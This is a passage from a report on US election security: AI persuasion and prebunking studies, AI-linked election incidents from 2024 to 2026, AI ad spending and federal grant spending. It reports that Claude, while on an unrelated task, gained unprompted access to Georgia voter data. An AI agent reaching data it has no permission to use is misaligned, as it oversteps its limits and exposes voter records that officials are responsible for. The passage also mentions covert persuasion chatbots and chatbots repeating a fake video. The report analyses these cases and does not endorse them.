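Most of these prebunking experiments have the same weakness as those on AI persuasion. Researchers showed a message to people who had agreed to take a survey, and usually measured the effect soon afterwards. Outside an experiment, a county's YouTube video has to compete for attention, just as a covert chatbot does. Anyone who discounts the evidence on AI persuasion because participants were sure to see the message should discount the evidence on prebunking for the same reason.

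People are also generally wary of corrections. Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They add that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. An election office needs only to reduce false beliefs, because its task is to convince people that officials counted the ballots correctly, whatever they think of the winner.

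Some of the strongest corrections may come from AI. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, more than ten times the effect of their own covert chatbot. Linch mentions one such trial in which belief fell by about 20% and the change lasted two months. Again, participants had to take part in a conversation, and the chatbot would still depend on what the county had published to correct a new local rumour.

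Local capacity therefore affects trust, though unevenly. Someone has to test the scanners, plan an audit that the public can watch and publish an explanation before the first accusation, and an office like Panton's may have no one free to do it. But a state could make one good video about slow counts for all its counties, which would cost much less than hiring a communications officer in each. Funding also can't supply someone like Lawler, because the Republican officials and candidates most able to reassure Republican voters decide for themselves whether to speak.

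Leaders' incentives can also change faster than any office can. Cassidy and Klepper (2024) reported in *The US election was largely trouble-free* that before and during Election Day, Trump accused Democrats of cheating, then stopped once he took the lead. This is one candidate on one night, and there is no comparison to show what he would have said had he lost. Still, it is hard to credit the change to local offices, because they had the same staff and money before and after he took the lead.

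## Do AI-enabled attacks fall on work that election offices do?

Local offices, AI companies and political leaders each have a good claim to be the decisive defence, and the incidents of 2024 to 2026 are one way to judge which is. If local capacity is the binding constraint, attackers using generative AI should often target things that a county or town controls, and better-staffed offices should be able to limit the damage. For each incident, it helps to know which of the five threats it involved, whether anyone used or needed AI, how quickly officials responded, who else could have stopped it and what harm followed.

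An election office can prevent some attacks but only respond to others. It can prevent an intrusion by fixing a security hole in its own website. It can't stop a stranger from cloning a politician's voice, but it can tell people who call the office that the message is false.

### False information about voting

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their vote for November, though people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted arranging the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, whose campaign said it had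 not known about the calls. Kramer paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

AI made the recording cheap and quick, but a good impressionist could have read the same script. Kramer also needed a list of phone numbers, a company to dial them and a false caller ID, none of which depended on AI. The state attorney general's office announced an investigation the next day and told voters to ignore the message. Town and city clerks, who run New Hampshire's elections, could tell anyone who phoned them that the message was false, but they did not know who had received it and had no power to block it. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, was much better placed to stop them.

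Regulators had more success than prosecutors. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law against artificial voices in unsolicited robocalls covers AI-cloned voices. Lingo Telecom later agreed to pay $1 million, and the commission fined Kramer $6 million over the false caller ID. New Hampshire charged him with felony voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. His defence argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, but that does not show how many people stayed home.

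Six months later, voters got false information even though nobody was trying to deceive them. After Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gave users false ballot deadlines for nine states, which implied that a new nominee could no longer appear on the ballot there. The error lasted more than a week. In early August, the secretaries of state of five of the nine states wrote to Elon Musk, the owner of X, and the company then had Grok direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, a federal site. Grok could have given the same false answers even if county clerks had posted every deadline correctly on their own pages.

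Lookalike websites are harder to count. *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Check Point, a cybersecurity company, found about 1,300 domains registered in January 2026 with "election" in the name and about 2,957 with "vote", or some 95 a day for "vote" alone. These counts can include harmless registrations, since candidates set up their own sites in January of an election year and "vote" can appear inside words such as "devoted". The figures show how many names someone watching for copies would have to check, not how many sites copied an election office. An office that finds a copy can report it, but the site's registrar or host has to take it down.

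### Staged footage of ballots

On October 24, 2024, a video on X appeared to show someone opening mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up the ones marked for Donald Trump. The county's Board of Elections said the same day that the video was fake and that the envelopes and other materials in it were not the county's. The next day the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed the video to Russian operatives. The makers had used an actor and props, and the agencies' statement did not mention AI.

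A week later another video showed a man who said he was a Haitian immigrant and had voted more than once in Georgia. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called it false the same day and asked social media companies to remove it. The next day the federal agencies again blamed Russian operatives.

Bucks County is probably the best single case for the capacity argument. Intelligence agencies could identify who made the video, but the county was best placed to say whether the envelopes were its own, and it did so before the federal attribution. It is less clear how much capacity this takes. Bucks has about 650,000 people, and a county that size can spare someone to deal with reporters for an afternoon. Comparing an envelope with one in the supply cupboard takes a few minutes even in Panton. A clerk working alone would be more likely to struggle with tasks such as noticing the video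 in time and getting news organisations to carry the answer.

The Brennan Center's tests of image tools showed that an operation like this no longer needs an actor. Making ten versions for ten counties would now cost little more than making one, and each county would have to check its own envelopes.

### Election Day 2026

Most of the digital attacks reported around Election Day, November 3, 2026, targeted websites. In *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, DiMolfetta (2026) described those attempts and five spikes in traffic to a state election office's ballot drop box locator. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation.

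Something similar happened in Washington, which may be the same state. In KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026), Secretary of State Steve Hobbs described a cyberattack on the online map of ballot drop boxes. A sharp increase in traffic took the page down until the state restored it. Hobbs said 72% of voters were using drop boxes, so a longer outage could have left many people unsure where to take a ballot. Some of the traffic in the last days of voting must come from voters looking for a box, and the number of visits alone doesn't show how many came from an attacker.

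The map was a state service, and no county could have defended it. A state service lets one technical team protect a page for voters in all 39 counties, but an attack can also make the page unavailable to all of them at once. When that happens, a county's own list of drop boxes becomes useful again.

Other disruptions that day did not require a computer. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bomb threat that briefly forced voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place. Equipment problems in Florida and in New York, where Westchester County's scanners failed, prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote.

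One widely reported attack does not belong in the record because its target, the Federal Election Commission, oversees campaign finance and does not run polling places or count ballots. A week before the election, hacking attempts led the commission to shut down its web-facing services, according to an email described in *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt* (Silverman, 2026). Political groups could not file their last-minute spending reports electronically.

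### Attacks on staff and on their time

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending AI-made voice messages in the names of senior US officials. That summer the State Department warned diplomats that someone had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio to contact foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Confirmed cases of voice cloning aimed at an election office are much harder to find, as are phishing emails to election staff that investigators have traced to a language model.

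The evidence on AI-drafted records requests is also weak, consisting mainly of an estimate for one federal department and the impressions of local officials. The evidence on AI-enabled voter challenges is even weaker, and software that compares lists of names existed before generative AI.

An AI system can also get into election data with no attacker involved, as Claude did in Georgia in 2026. This widens the job of whoever keeps such data, because security plans usually assume an intruder with a motive, who will pick a worthwhile target and stop when it gets too difficult. An AI agent working on an unrelated task may reach a government website simply because its task leads there, and it is as likely to reach a small county's site as a large one's. Whoever keeps the data can close the opening to both people and software, and the AI company can limit what its agents do on sites they have no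 permission to use.

### Nine incidents compared

The table lists the incidents that fit one of the five threats. It includes the video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, but leaves out the domain registrations because a registration is not an attack. The entry for Washington's map also covers the five traffic spikes, because the two may be reports of the same events.

| Incident | Threat | AI's part | Official response | Who else could have stopped it | Known harm |
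|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocall, January 2024 | How to vote | Used, but not essential | State warned voters the next day | Phone carrier, voice-cloning company | Not measured |
| Grok's false ballot deadlines, July 2024 | How to vote | Caused the error | Five secretaries of state wrote about two weeks later | X | Not measured |
| Bucks County ballot video, October 2024 | Belief in the count | None known | County denied it the same day | X | Not measured |
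| Georgia repeat-voter video, October 2024 | Belief in the count | None known | State denied it the same day | Social media companies | Not measured |
| Claude and Georgia voter data, 2026 | Office systems | Gained access unprompted | Officials saw no foul play | Anthropic | None reported |
| Talarico video, October 2026 | Choice of candidate | Probably made the video; chatbots repeated it | None, as it was outside their role | Google, Microsoft, platforms | Not measured |
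| Washington ballot-box map, 2026 | Office systems | None known | State restored the page | Web host | Page down for a time |
| Failed hacking attempts, November 2026 | Office systems | None known | Attempts failed | Possibly a vendor | None reported |
| Equipment faults in New York and Florida, November 2026 | Belief in the count | None known | Westchester bagged ballots and issued a statement | Equipment and ballot suppliers | Unfounded fraud claims |

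State or local election offices prevented, or could have prevented, four of the nine incidents: the access to Georgia's voter data, the map outage, the hacking attempts and the equipment faults. Officials could only respond to another four, which were the robocall, Grok's deadlines and the two staged videos. Only the Talarico video required no action from an election office.

Four of the incidents involved AI. An election office might have prevented one of them, the access to Georgia's data, depending on who was responsible for the security gap. Officials could respond to the robocall and the false deadlines but not prevent them. The fourth was the Talarico video. Of the five incidents with no known use of AI, three were preventable. In these incidents, attackers who used AI mostly created work for officials afterward, and most of the failures that better preparation could have avoided involved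 no known AI.

State officials led the response to both the robocall and the incorrect ballot deadlines Grok gave. Local offices are known to have led the response in Bucks County and Westchester, but neither case has been shown to involve AI. This counts against the claim that local capacity is the binding constraint, at least for the attacks that have come to light.

Only two of the nine incidents, Grok's error and Claude's access to voter data, could not have happened without AI. Both were accidents rather than attacks, and the surest remedy for either was a change by the company responsible. The exact shares mean little, because recoding one incident moves a share by 11 percentage points. The nine are also well-known cases and not a random sample, so they would seldom include something like a false notice that reached 200 people in one township.

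### AI advertising, which election offices do not police

Campaign advertising is the largest visible use of AI in American elections by spending. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counts ads generated or enhanced with AI. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the group found these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals in ads it already tracked. It then added up a tracking firm's estimates of what sponsors spent on each ad.

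| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| For the 2024 elections | – | Under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| September 4, 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 15, 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |

The October total comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The number of ads and the 2024 comparison appear in Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a higher figure from the journalism institute Poynter.

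On the October figures, spending rose at least 2,700-fold in two years, partly because it started close to zero. Most of the money paid for showing the ads, and an ad's full spending counts even if AI supplied only part of the ad. But the researchers call their total an undercount, because it is often impossible to tell whether an ad used AI. Ad spending of all kinds passed $7 billion, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the AI ads they found made up roughly 2% of it.

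Republican sponsors paid for 81% of the 220 ads and Democratic sponsors for 12%, and 27% of the ads disclosed the use of AI. Election offices have to stay neutral, so the extra work of responding to the ads falls on the campaigns. A PolitiFact article on AI ads in the Texas Senate race reported a warning that candidates would have to spend more time responding to false narratives.

Some state bodies help enforce disclosure laws. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) note in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* that oversight bodies such as state election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor new technology in campaigns. A bigger county election office would not relieve this shortage, because it is at the state level.

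Gueorguieva and colleagues also tested whether the laws change behaviour. They ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates in federal, state and local races between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Challengers used more of it than incumbents. In federal races, candidates in states with laws on AI election content used modestly less of it, but there was no such difference in state and municipal races.

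That is weak support for the idea that lawmakers hold the decisive controls, and the test is imperfect. Most of the laws cover only deceptive material, while the detectors picked up any AI text or image, including a harmless paragraph about a candidate's career. A law could stop the worst fakes without noticeably changing the total.

### Attacks that nobody reported

The quiet of Election Day 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because federal cuts in 2025 and 2026 left fewer people watching than in 2024. The report that analysts had noticed no foreign influence operation dates from 9:30 p.m. Eastern, when people in California and Washington could still vote, and it covers only that day. The Council on Foreign Relations had already linked October's Talarico video to Russia.

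Silence is stronger evidence when observers are more likely to notice an operation. Suppose, for illustration, that ten operations took place and observers had a 30% chance of catching each, independently of the others. The chance of their catching none would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so silence would be good evidence that there had not been ten. If there were fewer observers and the chance of catching each operation was 10%, the chance of silence would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so silence would be very weak evidence.

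Some kinds of attack are also much easier to see than others. A fake video has to reach a large audience to be effective, and that audience includes journalists and researchers. A phishing email goes to one clerk. If the clerk deletes it, usually nobody outside the office hears about it, and if the clerk opens the attachment, the office may not find out for months. The burden of records requests is spread over thousands of inboxes, and no single request looks like an attack.

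Proving that a machine wrote a message is harder. The text detector that Gueorguieva and colleagues used needs at least 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and they treat even its results on longer passages as estimates subject to error. Many phishing texts and some records requests are shorter than that, so an office could receive a hundred machine-written messages and have no good way to show that a machine wrote them.

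The missing entries are therefore concentrated in attacks on office systems and demands on office time, the two threats where local offices do most of the defending. The public record probably understates how many AI-enabled attacks reach these offices, but the size of the undercount is unknown. Supporters of the capacity argument cannot assume that the missing attacks are numerous, because gaps in the record are as consistent with a rare threat as with a common one.

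Large-scale harm would be harder to miss. If a false notice had sent thousands of voters to the wrong building, poll workers would have seen them arrive, and the number of provisional ballots would probably have jumped. A lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against large-scale harm than against attempts. A notice that kept 40 people at home in one township might leave no trace except a few puzzled calls to the clerk.

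## Does more money make election offices more secure?

Officials and their supporters usually ask for money to deal with attacks on office systems and demands on staff time. Congress has provided about $1.07 billion for election security since 2018, and private donors gave election offices hundreds of millions of dollars in 2020. It is therefore possible to see what the money bought and how quickly governments spent it, but much harder to tell whether it made elections more secure.

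### What elections cost and who pays

Estimates of the cost of American elections vary widely. Charles Stewart of MIT, in the Edward M. Kennedy Institute's *Bolstering Funding and Practices for Resilient Elections*, puts local spending at about $5 billion in a presidential election year, or around 0.23% of local government revenue. MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *The Cost of Conducting Elections* (2022) estimates $4 billion to $6 billion for a normal year. The R Street Institute's *Enhancing Security and Integrity Through Rethinking Election Funding* gives a figure of "at least $2 billion annually", and Paige Mellerio of the National Association of Counties estimates that local election departments spend between $1 billion and $2.6 billion.

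Some of these estimates cover only the weeks around an election, while others include the work between elections. Counties also record their spending differently. Mitchell Brown of Auburn University and Kathleen Hale of the Election Center, an association of election officials, compared seven counties in one state and found that the headings used for salaries and benefits varied by county. Many budgets leave out help from other departments.

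Stewart estimates that local governments pay about 85% of the cost of running elections, states 10% and the federal government 5%. Americans in an MIT survey guessed that 44% came from the federal government and only 23% from local government. Nearly half of them thought $5 billion was too much. These beliefs probably make it harder for a clerk to win a budget increase, since voters may assume that somebody else is paying.

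Most of the local money comes from general taxes. In 35 Kansas counties that listed their sources, more than 92% came from property and motor vehicle taxes. Many Oregon counties rely instead on fees for recording property sales. When the housing market slowed in 2023, one of those counties was $600,000 short and laid off staff just as the 2024 election season began.

Local decisions can also change election budgets much more than federal grants do. Charleston County, South Carolina, raised its election budget from $2 million to $5.3 million after election leaders took county commissioners on tours of their ageing facilities, according to the National Association of Counties. The whole state received about $16 million in federal security grants over eight years, or $2 million a year, which is less than that one county's increase.

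### The federal grants since 2018

The HAVA grants of the early 2000s mostly paid for new voting machines. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Congress revived the programme as election security grants. *Measuring the Impact of Recent Grants to Election Administrators* (Adler, Chapin and colleagues, 2024) lists the amounts up to 2024. The Election Assistance Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the figure for 2025, and Issue One gives the figure for 2026. The last two columns divide each amount by round figures of 10,000 jurisdictions and 200 million registered voters.

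| Fiscal year | Election security grants | Average per jurisdiction | Per registered voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $380 million | $38,000 | $1.90 |
| 2020 | $425 million | $42,500 | $2.13 |
| 2022 | $75 million | $7,500 | $0.38 |
| 2023 | $75 million | $7,500 | $0.38 |
| 2024 | $55 million | $5,500 | $0.28 |
| 2025 | $15 million | $1,500 | $0.08 |
| 2026 | $45 million | $4,500 | $0.23 |
| Total | $1,070 million | $107,000 | $5.35 |

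Congress provided nothing in 2019 or 2021. In 2020 it added $400 million in emergency money for running elections during the pandemic, which the table leaves out. States had to match 5% of the 2018 grants with their own money, and the requirement rose to 20% in 2020. They have two years to provide the match, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Security Funds*.

The average jurisdiction's share comes to about $11,900 a year over the nine years, which would not pay for one full-time employee. But most offices are much smaller than average, and the smallest three quarters have only about 2,100 voters each. At $5.35 a voter, such an office would have received about $11,400 in all, or less than $1,300 a year. A county with 100,000 voters would have received about $59,000 a year, which might pay for a technician if the county could count on the money.

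Small states do better than these averages suggest. Vermont received $9 million through 2025, about $14 per resident, while California received $88 million, roughly $2 per resident. If Vermont had divided its grants evenly by population, Panton would have received about $9,000 over eight years.

The grant money goes to states, which decide how much to pass on. Mellerio writes that counties often cannot access it directly. Some states buy equipment, software or training on the counties' behalf. Others reimburse counties for approved purchases, which helps only counties that can afford to pay first. Of the 160 state grant plans that Adler and colleagues read, only 28 mentioned passing money to counties. Kansas spent its whole 2022 grant at the state level, on its voter registration system, security and communications.

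The future of the grants is uncertain. The President's 2026 budget asked for no new grant money (Election Assistance Commission, *Fiscal Year 2026 EAC Congressional Budget Justification*, 2025), but Congress provided some anyway. Representative Steny Hoyer, a Democrat, told News From The States that Republicans had proposed cutting the 2027 grants by two thirds, to about $15 million.

### What the grants bought

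States reported what they spent in nine categories between 2020 and 2023. The amounts below come from Adler and colleagues and include the states' own matching funds. The last column matches each category to the five kinds of threat, though some of the matches are rough.

| Category | Spending, 2020–2023 | Share | Threat it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $204 million | 33.2% | Office systems and staff |
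| Voting equipment | $138 million | 22.5% | Belief in the count |
| Voting processes | $132 million | 21.5% | Mostly none; ordinary running of elections |
| Voter registration systems | $84 million | 13.7% | Office systems and staff |
| Voter education | $24 million | 3.8% | How to vote; belief in the count |
| Accessibility | $9 million | 1.4% | None |
| Auditing | $6 million | 1.0% | Belief in the count |
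| Physical security (2023 only) | $2 million | 0.3% | Belief in the count |
| Other | $16 million | 2.5% | Unclear |

Nearly half the money went to protecting office systems. Buying voting equipment helps people trust the count when it replaces paperless machines, but a new scanner that does the same job as the old one adds little protection against a fake video. No spending category covers demands on office time, and no money went to protecting voters' choice of candidate.

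Spending on voter education came to about three cents per registered voter each year. Only nine of the 160 plans mentioned combating false information about elections, and none of the nine dated from 2018. This fits officials' complaint that they lack the time and resources to educate voters. The grant rules allow spending on communications, so states could have used the money to help counties answer a false notice about a polling place, but few seem to have made this a priority.

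These accounts don't list staff separately either, so the share spent on salaries is unknown. As a rough guide, among the plans that discussed cybersecurity, the share that mentioned hiring cybersecurity staff fell from 38% in 2018 to 16% in 2022, as the grants shrank. Illinois is the clearest example of a state that did pay for staff. It had spent $9 million on its cyber navigators by September 2021, and set aside another $2 million for personnel until the end of 2024.

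Replacing voting machines could use up all the federal money and more. A report attached to the testimony of Hovland (2026), an EAC commissioner, estimated that replacing all the country's voting equipment in 2028 with machines that meet the newest federal standard would cost $2.71 billion. At the 2026 rate, federal grants would take 60 years to cover that. By 2028 the average machine will be 9.3 years old, and offices have usually replaced theirs after 9.7 years, so many will need to buy soon. Spending the next grant on scanners may therefore be sensible for a county but do little to protect it from phishing.

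### Why so much money stayed unspent

States have been slow to spend these grants. They had spent 27% of what they had received by the end of fiscal 2020, and 57% by the end of fiscal 2023. By September 2025, according to the Election Assistance Commission, they had spent $716 million of $1,020 million, or 70%. The $716 million is less than the $805 million Congress provided in 2018 and 2020 alone, so in effect some of the money had gone unspent for at least five years.

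Unspent grants are the main evidence that cash was not the tightest limit on election security. An office desperate for money should spend a grant quickly. A state that still has most of its 2020 grant seems to have been short of something else, such as staff to write contracts, a legislature's approval or a clear idea of what to buy.

Among other explanations, officials say that irregular grants are hard to spend well. Congress provided no election grants between 2010 and 2018, and since then the amounts have ranged from nothing to $425 million. A county that hires a technician with a one-off grant has to pay the salary itself when the money runs out, so it is safer to buy something that lasts or save for a large purchase. States had already budgeted more than 98% of the money unspent in 2024 for planned activities. Stewart calls this a "hoarding mentality" and adds that it makes some members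 of Congress doubt that federal help is necessary. Low spending then becomes an argument for smaller grants, which gives states more reason to save.

The rules also put no pressure on states to spend HAVA grants quickly, because the money stays available indefinitely. By contrast, states had to commit the 2020 pandemic money by December 31 of that year or return it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Elections Grant Programs*.

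Procurement takes time too. Maine received money for a new voter registration system in 2018 but didn't sign the $1.8 million contract until 2022. Louisiana had spent none of its $15.8 million grant by September 2025 because it was still working towards a contract for new voting machines, and the grant will cover only a small part of the price. In some states the legislature must also approve spending after the grant arrives, and some legislatures meet for only part of the year.

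The matching requirement is another common complaint, but it does not seem to explain much of the delay. American Samoa, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands do not have to match their grants, and together they had spent 77% of their money by September 2025, compared with 70% for the other grantees. Four very small grantees are too few to be conclusive, but a large effect would probably produce a wider gap.

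All states faced the same irregular funding, so it cannot explain why their spending differs so much. By September 2025, Nevada had spent all its grants, Georgia and Ohio about 99%, Oklahoma 30% and Arkansas 14%. The causes of those differences must lie within the states, in their procurement rules, legislatures and plans. The nine states that had spent less than half their money held only a quarter of the unspent total, though. California and Texas, which had each spent over 60%, together held almost a fifth.

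The unspent money is also weak evidence that local offices had enough, because most of it was in state accounts. A county clerk in Arkansas could be badly short of cash while the state held $11 million. The balance does give good reason to think that more federal money delivered this way would not quickly reach the offices that need it.

For threats that use AI, delays in spending may matter more than the amount spent. A state that takes four years to sign a contract is buying protection against the attacks of four years earlier. Counties can make small purchases more quickly, such as security keys for staff logins, if the state has already passed on the money.

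Colorado has tried a steadier model. It used to pay counties a fixed sum per voter, 80 or 90 cents, for certain November elections. Since 2024 it has paid a percentage of what each election costs them. Counties must send invoices, and the state had to hire someone whose main job is to check them. Hilary Rudy, the state's deputy elections director, says the cost of elections is still hard to forecast. But a county that knows the state will reimburse a share of its costs has more reason to fill a permanent post than one that receives a grant every few years.

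### General cybersecurity money

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021, provided about $1 billion over four years. That is as much as all the election security grants since 2018, but the program covers every kind of public body, including schools, hospitals, water systems and police departments. States must pass 80% of the money to local governments. Split equally among the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States, that share would have come to about $8,900 each over the four years.

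The programme does not reserve any money for elections. The Department of Homeland Security encouraged states to put election officials on the committees that plan the spending (Congressional Research Service 2026), but this does not guarantee them a grant. Mellerio writes that when county services compete for general federal security money, emergency management and public safety often take priority over elections. For a different set of homeland security grants, the department required states to spend 3% on elections in 2023 and 2024.

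An election office can still benefit from money that it never receives. If the county uses a grant to give every employee a second login step, the election staff get one too, and they may be safer than if they had bought their own. Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center, writing in The Fulcrum, credited the programme with leaving states better able to defend their systems than a decade ago. The accounts would record the login step as county cybersecurity, so the amount that reached elections is unknown and may be larger than the amount that election officials controlled. The programme is therefore a weak test of whether election offices are short of money, though it does suggest that some of their needs are best met through the county's technology budget.

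The four years of funding are over. Counties that used it for software subscriptions or staff have to find the money elsewhere, as they do when a one-off election grant runs out.

### Private money in 2020 and the laws against it

The largest recent increase in funding for local offices came from private donors. In 2020, as the pandemic raised costs, the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a nonprofit, gave more than $300 million to local election offices. Most of it came from Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. Offices used the money for expenses including hazard pay, equipment for processing mail ballots and new voting sites. A smaller programme at the University of Southern California gave about $2.5 million to counties in the South and Southwest, which used it to open more than 200 extra voting sites.

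These grants are a better test of local demand than the federal ones because they went straight to the offices. Both programmes funded every eligible office that applied. Christian Grose, who ran the California programme, surveyed local officials in 2020 and found that 41% of Republicans, 37% of Democrats and 37% of independents had sought private grants. The differences were not statistically significant. One official he quotes said the county funded police, schools and other critical needs first and "we are often forgotten".

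Researchers disagree about the effects of the money. Grose reports, from his own research, that the extra spending led counties to open more polling places and raised turnout. But he ran one of the programmes, and the counties that received money had chosen to apply. Officials who worried about the pandemic's effect on turnout were about twice as likely to have applied for and received a grant as those who did not, so the two groups of counties may have differed in other ways. The political scientists Apoorva Lal and Daniel Thompson tried to correct for this by comparing counties that received grants with others that had similar turnout and results in earlier elections. They found an effect on turnout close to zero and no sign that the grants had changed the result of the presidential election.

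The grants arrived during the pandemic, when keeping turnout steady may itself have been a success. Comparing counties with and without grants can't easily show this, because the counties without grants also managed to hold their elections.

State legislatures responded to private donations to election offices faster than researchers did. Eleven states banned or limited these donations in 2021 and nine more did so in 2022, according to NCSL's *Democracy Is Priceless but Elections Cost Big Bucks*. More than half the states now have such a law. Supporters of these laws argue that a donor could put pressure on an office, or appear to, and that taxpayers should fund elections because running them is a basic duty of government. These arguments are reasonable even if the 2020 grants were entirely neutral, since later ones might not be. Some critics of the grants also alleged a conspiracy to interfere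 in the election, for which the evidence is much weaker.

The bans would have done less damage to local offices if legislatures had replaced the money, but only Pennsylvania did. Its 2022 law pairs a ban with $45 million a year for counties, as much as the federal government gave the whole country in 2026. In 2024 all but two of its 67 counties applied. The law lists nine permitted uses, including printing ballots, paying poll workers, maintaining voter lists and securing the places where staff count votes, but not cybersecurity or voter education. The money could still help indirectly, because a county that no longer pays for its own ballots can spend the savings on something else.

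That flexibility is also a weakness. Al Schmidt, who oversees Pennsylvania's elections as secretary of the commonwealth, wants the law to require counties to maintain their own election budgets, so that the state grant adds to local money instead of replacing it. A county that receives any grant could cut its own election budget by the same amount, which would leave the office no stronger, whatever the expenditure reports show.

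### Evidence that spending improves security

Studies of election spending have mostly measured turnout, polling places and confidence. The evidence on security is largely a collection of examples. Cranston, Rhode Island, used federal grants to replace old network equipment and give its staff physical keys for logging in, which make a stolen password much less useful. Maricopa County, Arizona, moved its servers into a glass room that the public can see and bought devices that stop anyone plugging unauthorised equipment into its network. A state official in Wisconsin said that local officials could not have attended training without the grants. These measures would help against phishing, intrusion or rumours about the count, but none of the examples includes a comparison with an office that went without them.

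North Carolina's example comes closest to a real test. After a cyberattack on a county government in February 2020, the state elections board used federal money to assemble emergency kits of laptops, software, mobile internet and batteries, and placed them at eight sites around the state. When Hurricane Helene cut power and internet connections before the 2024 election, counties used the kits to stay connected. The kits should work equally well if ransomware takes down a county's network. One purchase by the state covered all 100 counties, including those that could never have justified buying their own.

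Spending a grant does not guarantee that a known weakness gets fixed. Georgia had spent almost all of its $26.8 million in grant money by September 2025, yet in 2026 its counties still lacked the vendor's patch for their vote-counting software. Louisiana, which had spent none of its grant money, still used paperless machines. State decisions about software caused the delay in Georgia, and procurement caused the delay in Louisiana, so bigger budgets for county clerks would not have solved either problem.

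Tisler counts several basic protections, such as a second login step and regular software updates, as low-cost. If money were the main obstacle, we would expect offices to have adopted these first. Most states now require a second login step for their voter registration databases. But in 2024, six years after the security grants began, fewer than a third of election office websites had a .gov address. This is partly because some offices share control of their sites with the county, a problem that money cannot readily fix.

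Small offices may be an exception. Even cheap protections take staff time, and the hours needed are roughly the same whether an office serves 500 voters or 50,000. If setting up secure logins and a new website takes 40 hours, a county technician can do it in one week, but a clerk who spends four hours a week on elections in quiet periods needs ten. Data from several states in the Institute for Responsive Government's *State and Local Spending on the Administration of Elections* also suggest that small counties may pay more per voter to run elections. Grants allocated by population therefore give the least to the offices where each protection costs the most per voter. Neighbouring counties can avoid some of this cost by sharing a technician or a lawyer, which the National Association of Counties recommends for small and rural places.

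The grant formula could provide a better test than any of these examples. Vermont and Wyoming each received several times as much per resident as large states did, for reasons unrelated to how well their offices were run. If money improves security, offices in the smallest states should be more likely to use official web addresses and secure logins than similar offices in slightly larger states. Researchers would need to account for how much of its grant each state had spent, since Wyoming had used less than half.

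## Did local offices or shared services secure elections from 2016 to 2020?

Hiring a security specialist at $100,000 a year for each of the country's roughly 10,300 election jurisdictions would cost about $1 billion a year, almost as much as all federal election security grants since 2018 combined. The specialist in Panton would have little to do for most of the year. Some people conclude that small offices will never have this expertise themselves and instead need shared services they trust enough to use. The Brennan Center for Justice made a similar argument in a 2025 report on state leadership in election security. It described local officials as experts in running elections who often cannot secure the technology on their own, and it favoured services that one body builds for offices of every size.

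The response to Russian interference in 2016 is the best American test of this view. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, recalled that federal officials looked for help to offer the states that summer and realised they had very little. By 2020 federal agencies were offering free scans, security tests, training and threat warnings.

### Illinois and the warnings of 2016

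On June 23, 2016, Russian hackers got into Illinois's voter registration database through the state's online registration website. They used SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a form field meant for something like a name or address. The traffic was light at first, and staff at the State Board of Elections did not notice it for almost three weeks. They took the website and the database offline on July 13 and had both running again by July 28. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), the hackers gained access to as many as 200,000 of 14 million voter records. They could have altered or deleted data, but the committee knew of no evidence that they had. The website and the database belonged to the state, so extra staff in a county clerk's office would not have fixed the flaw.

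In August the FBI sent states' technical staff a list of internet addresses linked to the Illinois attack, without mentioning Russia. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then asked states to search their logs for the same addresses. It worked with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a warning network for state and local governments. Twenty more states turned out to have had contact with at least one of the addresses, and DHS later judged that Russia had probably scanned all 50.

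The warnings did little good. State technicians saw the list as a few more suspicious addresses among thousands, and very few technology directors told election officials about it. Many state election officials did not learn that Russia was responsible until June 2017, when they heard it from the press or a Senate hearing.

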